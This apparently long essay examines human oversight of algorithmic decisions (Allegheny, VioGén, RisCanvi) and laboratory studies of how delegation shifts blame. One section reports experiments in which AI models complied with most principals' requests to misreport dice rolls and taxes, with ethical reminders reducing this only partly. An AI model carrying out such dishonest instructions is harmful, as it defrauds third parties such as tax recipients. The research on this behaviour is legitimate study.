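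### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, bills and official guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by "solely" automated means, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume abilities that people mostly lack.

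An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding any person to the process. Officials who have discretion need to know which recommendations to reject, and Green finds that they usually choose badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The documents that ask for meaningful oversight don't define it, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the system and weigh all the relevant information. In the experiments Green cites, explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more. Risk scores also led people to give more weight to risk without noticing.

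Green also concludes from this that oversight rules do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania defended its child-welfare algorithm by saying that it had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then answered critics by calling it merely a second opinion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they used their discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

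Green thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they don't trust it without frequent human corrections. He would require an agency to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and the public would have to approve the plan before the agency could begin. He doesn't propose removing the human and leaving the algorithm in charge.

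Green's evidence that people correct algorithms badly is substantial, although whether an override counts as harmful sometimes depends on values. A judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may simply give more weight to public safety, but that doesn't explain why defendants with the same score fare differently by race. The evidence that oversight rules protect bad systems is weaker. Green shows that officials cite human discretion when critics attack an algorithm, but not that they would have abandoned the algorithm without that argument. This matters a lot for the benefits agency, because a caseworker who catches only five of the 100 errors still saves five people's income each month, and does harm only if the agency would otherwise have fixed the model.

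Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept much of this criticism. They agree that overseers miss errors and introduce new ones, and that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. But they treat these as organisational problems that an employer can sometimes solve by choosing suitable people and giving them training, time and the power to intervene. They disagree with Green mainly about how often that will work, which is hard to settle without looking at reviewers who had those advantages.

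### The screeners who noticed

The best-known example comes from Allegheny County, whose defence Green criticised. Staff there answer calls about possible child abuse and neglect and decide which to "screen in" for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would end up in care was high enough, the tool displayed a message that an investigation was mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

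A technical fault caused the system to read certain records as zero, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong. It would be unethical to show workers wrong scores on purpose in cases involving real children, but De-Arteaga and colleagues could reconstruct the correct scores afterwards and see what the workers had done. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, leaving out those in which the workers had no discretion.

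Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they screened in about the same share of calls no matter how low the displayed score was, even when the fault had lowered it by more than 12 points. The workers evidently judged the danger from information other than the score.

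Their decisions changed when the tool arrived, so they weren't avoiding its errors simply by ignoring it. The share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45%, but among calls that the correct scores marked as mandatory, it rose from 58% to 71%. They seem to have followed the tool more when it was right than when it was wrong, as a good reviewer should.

The comparison so far assumes that the corrected score was right, but even a model without a technical fault makes mistakes. The investigations provide a partial check. When workers screened in a call with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher, more than half of the investigations led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% for other calls in that range. The social workers who visited these families thus found more need in the cases that screeners had picked out despite the score.

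The screeners did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, and the rate fell only to 57% for calls it marked by mistake, so more than half of these errors led to an investigation. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged the screeners from screening these calls out, or they may have thought an unnecessary visit was better than leaving a child in danger.

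De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners succeeded. The screeners had heard the call, which the model had not processed, and could look up the original records that the fault had garbled. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Someone who joined the county afterwards might never acquire that skill, so the study can't show that the protection would last. The benefits caseworker who sees only "95, non-compliant" has no equivalent of the call. Green mentions the Allegheny study as an exception to the usual pattern, and the exception seems to depend on the reviewers having evidence that the machine lacked.

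The workers also compensated for the fault without identifying it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have spotted it if the tool had displayed the values it was using, but add that they might then have trusted those values and stopped looking at the records. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs and repairs the system. The workers provided real-time oversight. An analyst who compared their decisions with the scores might have provided systemic oversight, because experienced workers kept sending low-scoring calls for investigation, which was a sign of trouble.

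### How to measure what a reviewer adds

An *override* is a human decision that departs from the machine's recommendation, rightly or wrongly. Overrides are easy to count, so agencies may be tempted to use the count to measure how seriously staff take their reviews. Green notes that European and British data-protection guidance has encouraged this by warning that a decision may be considered solely automated if humans agree with the system too often.

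Two hypothetical reviewers at the benefits agency each receive 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Reviewer A corrects 30 of the wrong ones but also wrongly changes 90 of the 900 correct ones. Reviewer B corrects 45 and wrongly changes five. The table adds three extreme cases for comparison.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Override rate | Wrong decisions that remain |
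|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 30 | 90 | 12% | 160 |
| Reviewer B | 45 | 5 | 5% | 60 |
| Reverses 100 at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

Reviewer A overrides more than twice as often as B but leaves more wrong decisions than approving every recommendation would. B removes 40% of the model's errors. The perfect reviewer and the one who reverses cases at random have the same override rate, so an agency that ordered its staff to override 10% of recommendations could end up with either. Douer and Meyer's measure of the human share doesn't solve this problem, since it would put A's share of the decision at about 12% and B's at about 6%.

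Wrong decisions also differ in how much harm they do. When A spoils a correct stop, someone keeps money they aren't entitled to. At $600 a case, A's 90 spoiled stops cost the agency $54,000 a month. A's 30 corrections preserve $18,000 for people who are owed it and may need it for rent. If wrongly stopping a payment is more than three times as bad as wrongly continuing one, even A is better than no reviewer. Reviewer B is better than A however the two errors are weighted, because B corrects more and spoils less.

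An override rate is more informative if the agency also knows the model's error rate, because reviewers can't correct more recommendations than they override. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and staff override 1%, they have corrected at most a tenth of the errors. A very low override rate can therefore show that review is failing. Review may also be failing when the rate is high, because the overrides may be unjustified.

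To fill in the rest of the table, the agency has to find out which recommendations were wrong. Appeals aren't enough, because most of the people it has wronged never appeal. It could have an independent panel decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the model's recommendation or the reviewer's decision. The panel would need more evidence than the reviewer had, or it would miss the same hospital stays. The sample would also need to be fairly large. Among 200 cases, about 20 recommendations would be wrong. A would correct about six of them and B about nine, and chance could easily reverse that order. The difference in spoiled decisions would be much clearer, at about 18 for A and one for B. To test error detection properly, the agency could mix in cases with known errors, as long as it sent no letters about them.

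Even these figures cover only the recommendations that reach a reviewer, so they exclude claimants whom the model overlooked. They also don't show how the reviewer would have decided alone. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and reserve "synergy" for cases in which human and machine together do better than either does alone. Reviewer B clearly improves on the machine, but to find out whether the machine also improves on B, the agency would need to record B's opinion of some cases before showing B the recommendation.

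### Override rates in Poland, Spain and Catalonia

Few agencies publish anything like that table, but three European systems have produced some evidence of how often officials disagree with a score.

In 2014 Poland began dividing unemployed people into three groups, each with access to different kinds of help. A computer calculated each person's group from 24 pieces of information, and a job centre clerk could accept or refuse the result. Early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* indicate that clerks refused just under one result in 100. Most clerks lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. About 30% of people fell into the third group, for which job centres had little to offer, so someone wrongly placed there could lose access to most of the available help.

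Nobody knows how many of the system's results were wrong, so nobody knows how many the clerks could have corrected. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the system was useless in their daily work and 80% said it needed changing. Their staff still signed almost everything it produced, which suggests that the low override rate reflected workload and fear more than confidence in the system. Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that the government had breached the constitution by deciding what data the system would use without an act of parliament. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019.

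Clerks could also influence the result without overriding it. They had to match each person's answers to a list of options, such as the 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch reports that in some places staff may have adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who did that by choosing a different option would have changed the outcome without any override appearing in the records.

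Spain's VioGén system, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will suffer it again. The level of risk helps determine whether she receives protection such as regular police patrols. Reports commonly say that officers accept the automatic result in 95% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes that figure to a 2014 study. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit that began in 2021, repeats it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, attributes it to officials. The same round number may have recurred over ten years because officers' behaviour has been stable, or because everyone is quoting the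 same old count.

The 5% figure alone doesn't prove Eticas's conclusion that the police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Officers fill in the form that produces the score, and the current protocol, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), tells them to check the answers against witnesses, relatives and documents where they can. An officer who has done this well has already affected the result and may have little reason to change it. And 5% isn't negligible in a system this large. If the rate had held for all of the more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007, officers would have changed over 350,000.

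Under the protocol, the officer makes the final decision, whether or not it matches the system's rating. In practice, officers may only raise a rating, and only because of signs of danger that the form doesn't capture. They need no such grounds to accept it. As in Allegheny County, the rule makes it harder to reduce protection than to increase it, which is a defensible choice when the worst mistake is a death. But an officer who thinks a rating is too high can't lower it at this stage, so the override rate measures disagreement only with ratings that officers think are too low.

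The investigation found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women (56%) had received a negligible or low rating. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of the women in active cases in November 2024 had ratings that implied little risk. Women with low ratings therefore made up a smaller share of those killed than of those in the system. The two figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the score carries some information. They don't show how many of the 55 women an attentive officer could have identified from evidence outside the form, and we would need to know that to judge the officers' reviews.

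The 95% figure describes a system that Spain has since replaced, and it may not apply to the new one. VioGén-2 replaced the original platform in October 2024 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025), and the new protocol took effect in the middle of 2025. The system can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk, and the police must enter more information about her. Its accuracy is still disputed. In October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, 2026). According to Borraz (*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, 2026), the Interior Ministry is preparing another protocol for the next government to introduce, with new risk factors drawn from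 dozens of murders and attempted murders.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. Prison professionals also make their own evaluation. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that the two match in the great majority of cases. Eticas interprets this as staff accepting the algorithm's result by default, but staff and algorithm might also agree because both are competent. The computer scientist Castillo Ocaranza, whose group has studied the tool, describes it as about as accurate as human experts but more lenient. If experts would be stricter without the tool, close agreement would mean that it changes at least some of their opinions, which gives Eticas's interpretation some support.

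Whether prisoners are better off for it depends on how good the scores are, and the evidence is mixed. Eticas cites a study of 410 prisoners on temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7% of those the tool rated a medium or high risk for violence did not reoffend. Those ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since a person at medium risk may well not reoffend. Euronews (2024) reports that the tool began to distinguish between types of reoffending in 2016. It also reports that a later audit, based on data from 2015 to 2020, found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, although the tool failed to detect that prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend.

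In February 2025 the Catalan government said it would update the algorithm that year, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The more basic problem in the study Ara covered was that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had not yet assessed them or their last assessment was more than six months old. Those prisoners don't appear in any override rate, since staff had no current score to agree or disagree with.

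## How intermediaries move blame up and down the chain

Override rates measure what reviewers do with the recommendations they receive. At the benefits agency, the director decides a lot before any caseworker opens a file, by buying the model, choosing the score at which it recommends a stop and setting a target of 1,000 stops a month. But the director never selects the woman in hospital. If a journalist asks about her, the agency can truthfully say that a caseworker approved her case.

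Machiavelli advised princes to leave unpopular measures to others and hand out favours themselves. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) found a modern version of this advice on the website of the McShane Group, a consultancy that supplied temporary executives to firms in trouble. It told clients that an interim executive could make the unpopular decisions and move on, so that the permanent successor would start "untainted" by the resentment. This works only if the people who suffer from a decision blame the intermediary. Economists have tested in the laboratory whether they do, and whether using an intermediary also makes the decision harsher.

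### Choosing someone who will be selfish

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which "principals" had money they could share with a recipient. Some principals repeatedly decided how much to share, while others hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing.

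A principal could get a mean result without ordering it, by hiring an agent who shared little. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible for the result and the agent feels that they are only carrying out orders. A benefits director could do much the same by renewing the contract of whichever vendor's model stops the most payments. The director would never have asked for wrongful stops, and the vendor would only be supplying what the customer seemed to want.

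### Telling a machine to cheat

People who delegate to a machine can also choose how precisely to instruct it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vaguer instructions lead to more cheating. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. Honest reporting earned 35 cents in total, and reporting a six every time earned 60.

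One group reported the rolls themselves. Everyone else instructed a simple program through one of three interfaces. Some participants wrote rules for which number the program would report for each roll. Others chose one of three sets of training data: one honest, one with some inflated reports and one with only sixes. The rest set a goal on a seven-position dial, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

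| How participants reported | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Enter a false number | 95% |
| Rules | Write down the false number for each roll | about 75% |
| Example data | Pick a dataset with false reports in it | about 50% |
| Goal | Turn the dial away from accuracy | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same percentages among those who delegated. Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can get false reports without deciding to report a two as a six.

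Köbis and colleagues counted only one of the dial's seven positions as honest, which exaggerates the dial's effect. People who turned it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time, so the 15% figure is a poor measure of how many people stay honest when they set a goal. The dial did increase cheating, though, since the main result also held when the researchers compared the numbers that participants' choices produced. Vagueness also can't explain why honesty fell to 75% among people who wrote rules, since they had to spell out every false number. Perhaps writing an instruction in advance feels less like lying than entering a false report.

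The benefits director has a similar choice of instructions. Few directors would sign a rule to "stop payments to people who miss an interview because they are in hospital". A target of 1,000 stops a month can produce the same letters, and the director can sincerely deny having wanted them. But Köbis and colleagues also point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. A threshold is saved in a settings file with a date, while a hint to a deputy may leave no record.

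### Who refuses to cheat

In a third study, 390 principals wrote instructions in ordinary language, one set for a human agent and one for an AI model. They said they had asked for some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with written rules. What they asked of people and of machines did not clearly differ.

Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to follow principals' instructions and offered them a bonus for reporting what the principal wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible, many gave up the bonus and reported honestly, whereas GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

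A fourth study used a tax return instead of a die. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the Red Cross. Principals intended to cheat slightly more through a machine. On average, they wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, compared with 85.0% for a human agent. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, while the models carried out about 60% on taxes and 95% on dice. Replacing human agents with these models therefore changed how often agents refused to cheat more than it changed what principals asked for.

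Köbis and colleagues tested three messages as safeguards. One reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another said that misreporting the die roll was dishonest, and a third forbade misreporting it. They put each message either in the background instructions that a company gives a model or at the end of the principal's request. The ban worked best at the end of the request, but a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to add it. In the dice task, GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest under every version, while the other three still cheated in most cases unless the ban came at the end of the request. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently, but the results for the human principals are less likely to be out of date.

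Another remedy is for systems to always offer the option not to delegate. Köbis and colleagues suggest this because, after trying all the options, 74% of participants in each of the two later studies said they would rather do their own reporting in future. But when principals could choose agents based on past reports, as an employer might, they preferred the dishonest ones and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

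### Whom the victims punish

Bartling and Fischbacher studied whether delegating a decision shifts the blame for it. Students in Zurich played in groups of four, with a first player (A), a possible delegate (B) and two receivers. A could split 20 points fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and B and one for each receiver. A could also hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

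| What happened | Taken from A | Taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated and B chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |

By delegating, A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment for an outcome that paid A the same. Players seem to have expected this, since only 17% of As delegated when receivers couldn't punish anyone, but 56% did when receivers could. Delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers never learned to punish A more for delegating, and the share of As who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second.

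Delegation didn't make outcomes worse in this game. Most Bs chose the fair split, and 61% of groups ended with it, about the same as when A had to decide. Recipients did much worse in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, probably because principals could choose their agents. A director may therefore gain protection from blame by handing decisions to a caseworker picked at random. To get harsher decisions as well, the director would need some control over who makes them.

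Machiavelli's advice about favours also has experimental support. In *Receiving Credit*, Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) had receivers give rewards instead of punishments, and receivers rewarded A more for choosing the fair split than for leaving the decision to a B who chose it. They also repeated the punishment version online with American students and found the same pattern as in Zurich. A director who cared only about reputation would leave the stop letters to the caseworkers and announce the back payments in person.

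### A formula for sharing out responsibility

Bartling and Fischbacher also proposed a formula, which gives each player a share of responsibility according to how much that player raised the chance of the bad outcome. Call the chance of an unfair split *p*₀ before anyone acts and *p*₁ after A delegates. B's unfair choice then raises it to 1. A's share is:

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / ((*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁))

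B's share is the rest. A player who lowers the chance of the bad outcome has no share.

In the Zurich game, 17% of As chose the unfair split themselves and 56% delegated the choice to B. Of the Bs who had to decide, 40% chose unfairly. The chance of an unfair split was therefore about 0.39 before A acted (*p*₀ = 0.17 + 0.56 × 0.40) and 0.40 after A delegated (*p*₁). Delegating raised the chance by 0.01 and B's unfair choice raised it by another 0.60, which makes A about 2% responsible and B 98%.

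The receivers punished A more than the formula predicted. When A delegated the choice and B chose unfairly, 25% of the points they took from the two players came from A, perhaps because A could have guaranteed a fair split and didn't. Even so, the formula explained 42% of the variation in punishment across the experiments, compared with 29% for a measure of how unkind each player's action was and 21% for the outcome alone.

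By this measure, the shares of responsibility depend heavily on what people expect the intermediary to do. The more convincingly the agency advertises its careful human review, the more of the blame falls on the reviewer when the review fails. Suppose the benefits director unexpectedly adopts a model that wrongly flags about 1% of the claimants who are entitled to their money. If everyone knows that the caseworker approves 99% of flags, the director's decision raises a claimant's risk from zero to about 1%, and the caseworker's signature raises a flagged claimant's risk from 99% to 100%. They are about equally responsible. If everyone believes that the caseworker catches 70% of errors, the director's decision raises the risk to only 0.3%, while the signature raises it from 30% to 100%, and the caseworker bears more than 99% of the responsibility.

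The biggest increase in the first case, from 1% to 99%, occurs when the model flags the claimant. The formula assigns that increase to nobody, because Bartling and Fischbacher assume that only people can be responsible. Assigning it to nobody is reasonable when the increase comes from a die, but more doubtful when it comes from a model whose error rate the director has read.

### Intermediaries without power

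The Bs in Zurich could have chosen the fair split, so there is a good case for blaming those who didn't. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) let intermediaries choose only between two unfair outcomes. First players who delegated to them still lost less to punishment, and earned more, than those who made the selfish choice directly. The intermediaries lost more to punishment than they did when the first player made the choice, although they could not make the outcome fair. A caseworker whose only options are "approve" and "return for processing" is in the same position.

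Bartling and Fischbacher describe a related experiment by Coffman (2011), in which an onlooker could punish only the first player. Some first players took all of an intermediary's $10, which left the intermediary nothing to share with a recipient. Onlookers punished them less than first players who had kept $10 from the recipient directly. The intermediary's presence reduced the punishment even though onlookers could not punish the intermediary instead.

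Longer chains have more people to blame. In an experiment by Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022, *Blame and Praise*), five people voted in turn for a fair or an unfair split, and the majority won. Recipients saw the whole sequence of votes before punishing anyone. When the unfair split won, they took an average of 1.52 points from the person whose vote settled it, 1.18 from the first person to vote for it and 0.99 from the second. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance, so people don't seem to blame someone more for being the first to vote for an unfair split. Recipients took less from those who voted for it after it had already won.

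Punishment depended more on how someone voted than on their place in the sequence, and the extra punishment for the deciding voter disappeared when recipients could also give rewards. These are averages, and individual recipients differed a lot. When punishment was the only option, half of the 30 recipients punished little or not at all, some mainly punished the deciding voter, others punished anyone who had voted unfairly, and two punished whoever had started it. A caseworker and a team leader who sign the same wrong letter could therefore face quite different reactions depending on who hears the complaint.

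If the pattern carried over to the benefits agency, the last person able to stop a letter would be blamed somewhat more than the analyst who sent the list. It might not carry over, because the voters in Anselm and colleagues' experiment all had the same choice and the same information. The experiment also had no equivalent of the director, who sets the terms on which everyone else decides but never decides an individual claimant's case.

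### When the boss gets the blame

Some research points the other way. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it, and they held the first company more responsible. This tendency should protect the clerk who posts the letters, but it helps the caseworker only if people recognise the director's choices as decisions. The agency's records list the caseworker's signature under "decision" and the threshold of 80 under "system configuration".

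Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Why the boss always gets the blame* reports an experiment in which people blamed a boss more than an employee whether or not the boss had made the poor decision. This is hard to reconcile with the punishment in Zurich unless rank itself matters. There, Bartling and Fischbacher assigned the roles at random, and A's only authority over B was to hand over the choice. A real director has a title, a larger salary and a duty to supervise, which all give the public reasons to be angry. Delegation probably protects a director best when few people know who the director is or what the director chose.

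### Crumple zones and laundering

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash so that less of the force reaches the passengers. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that a human operator can play a similar role in an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest person.

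One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which early accounts blamed largely on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators had formal control of the reactor but a misleading picture of its state, much like a caseworker who can block any decision to stop a payment but sees only "95, non-compliant".

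Elish's term "crumple zone" applies to a person whose blame for an automated system is out of proportion to their control over it. An investigator therefore has to establish how much control the person had before using the term. A caseworker who had the hospital letter on file, plenty of time and a working veto deserves some of the blame.

Philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham looked at the other end of the chain in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). "Agency" here means a person's capacity to act. People launder their agency when they use a technology or process to do something they are responsible for, and let that process keep others from demanding an account of the bad results. One of their examples is the use of algorithms to evaluate schoolteachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher because of a low score can present the dismissal as a finding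 about the teacher, even though the district chose to use the score and decided what would follow from it.

*Responsibility laundering*, a slightly broader idea, means routing a decision through people or machines so that those who shaped it appear not to have made it. A caseworker's signature can do this as well as a score can. Delegation alone isn't laundering. A director who delegates work but publishes the threshold and the error rate, and answers in person for wrongful stops, hasn't hidden anything. Laundering also differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. In laundering, at least one person does meet them, but outsiders have trouble seeing who.

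Suppose the woman in hospital loses her home, and the director tells a parliamentary committee that the model is right nine times in ten and that a trained caseworker reviews every case. Both statements are true. But omitting the monthly target makes the director harder to question, and mentioning the review directs attention to the caseworker, who had 7.2 minutes for the file and didn't phone the hospital. If the agency then disciplines the caseworker, the same chain has obscured the director's responsibility and left the caseworker to absorb the blame.

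Laundering and crumple zones can also occur separately. If the director blames "a system error" and nobody faces any consequences, there is only laundering. The caseworker can still become a crumple zone when the director accepts responsibility in public, for example if newspapers print the caseworker's photograph anyway. Neither has to be planned. In Köbis and colleagues' second study, about half of the participants delegated whichever interface they had, so the interfaces that made cheating easy to deny didn't lead more people to delegate, but they did affect what people did afterward.

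### Blame when an AI is involved

A machine intermediary might protect the person above it from blame more or less than a human one would. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, had 149 people in Germany solve picture puzzles and then choose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. The agent was either another participant or an equally accurate algorithm. The person whose pay was at stake could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4.

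After a failure, people on average still gave the chooser a small reward. Choosers received €0.44 more if a machine had failed on their behalf than if their own answer had been wrong. With a human agent the difference was only €0.10, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may offer better protection from punishment than people do. The evidence is weak, because the result for machines was only just statistically significant and they didn't test whether the machine difference was larger than the human one. About as many participants delegated to a person as to a machine, so they didn't exploit the protection.

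Using a human agent gave much less protection here than in Zurich, perhaps because the Zurich delegates had enriched themselves at the receivers' expense, while Feier and colleagues' human agents had only got a puzzle wrong. A caseworker who overlooks a hospital stay is more like the puzzle solvers, so this experiment may be a better guide to how claimants would treat the director.

Feier and colleagues studied people who hand a task over, while *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examined people who work alongside an AI system. Across four studies, 1,801 participants read that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loan applications, but were not told which member was at fault. The team paired an employee with either an AI system or another employee. Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility, from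 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). Some imagined being the employee.

| Mistake | Employee | Share with an AI partner | Share with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client information (study 2) | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans clients couldn't repay (study 3) | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 |
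| Discrimination (study 4) | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. The gap ranged from 7 points to 13 or 14 (the paper gives two figures for the largest). It was about as big for a filing error as for falsifying clients' finances, and it appeared even when the extra blame fell on the participants themselves.

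The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the AI and the employee, so any share they didn't give the AI had to go to the employee. They couldn't blame the bank's managers or the firm that built the system, so the studies can't show whether involving an AI reduces the blame placed on the managers or the firm. Participants also gave the AI a good deal of the responsibility, including slightly more than half in the first study.

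Nyilasy and colleagues think people blame whichever member of the team seems freer to choose. In their second study, differences in how autonomous the team members seemed statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average gap of 12.2. In the fourth, beliefs about the partner's mental abilities explained none of the gap. The researchers suggest that the effect could reverse if people knew that procedures tightly constrained the employee, but they haven't tested this. The case matters because overseers who had a single button in Faas and colleagues' experiment felt less responsible for a crash. A caseworker with similarly limited control could feel little responsibility and still get most of the blame if the public didn't know about those limits.

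These results may be compatible with earlier research that seems to contradict them. Feier and colleagues cite work by Shank and colleagues in which people found less fault with humans who monitored an AI than with humans who worked alone. Nyilasy and colleagues instead compared people who had an AI partner with people who had a human one. An AI may reduce the blame on a person who would otherwise bear all of it, but by less than a human colleague would.

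### From the nurse to the board

*In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 study with 780 participants, used a scenario involving people at both the top and bottom of a chain. In the scenario, a hospital's AI system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it. In some versions, the nurse had to authorise each decision (a human "in the loop"). In others, the nurse intervened only when necessary ("on the loop") or had no part once the system was running ("out of the loop").

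The AI's rating was effectively the same whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. The ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board barely differed between "in" and "on", but all three differed clearly when the nurse was "out", by more than 1.39 standard deviations for the nurse and more than 0.73 for the IT staff and the board. Presumably taking the nurse out of the loop moved blame upwards. These participants seem to have cared mainly about whether the nurse was there at all, and less about whether the nurse had to approve each decision or merely stood by, a distinction that lawyers and scholars put a lot of weight on. A hospital that moved its nurses from approving every decision to watching over the system would give them less power, but apparently would not reduce the blame they faced.

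A second experiment, with 520 of the participants, also varied how well the hospital had set up the system. In the good version, the system responded reliably to the considerations that the people involved thought decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities, limits and likely effects. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set these two conditions for meaningful human control. When the system failed to meet them, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but their rating of the nurse didn't change. Design quality explained only about 2% of the variation in blame for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

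Participants blamed the board more without blaming the nurse less, which was possible because they rated each party separately. An inquiry that exposes a badly designed system may therefore increase the pressure on those who commissioned the system without reducing the blame on the person who operated it.

### Whether the blame disappears

The Zurich experiments provide a rough test of whether delegation shifts blame or reduces it. When A chose the unfair split directly, receivers took a total of 5.02 points from A and B. When A delegated and B chose it, they took 5.27. The total hardly changed, so delegating to a person moved the punishment without reducing it.

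In another version, A could delegate only to a die with a known 40% chance of an unfair result. If the die came up unfair, A lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. B, who had done nothing in either case, lost 0.68 when the die came up unfair and 0.35 when A chose directly. Total punishment therefore fell by about a quarter, from 4.99 to 3.66. Coffman's onlookers also punished less overall when they couldn't punish the intermediary. An AI model resembles a die in having no money to lose, though people may well be angrier with someone who relies on a bad model than with someone who gambles.

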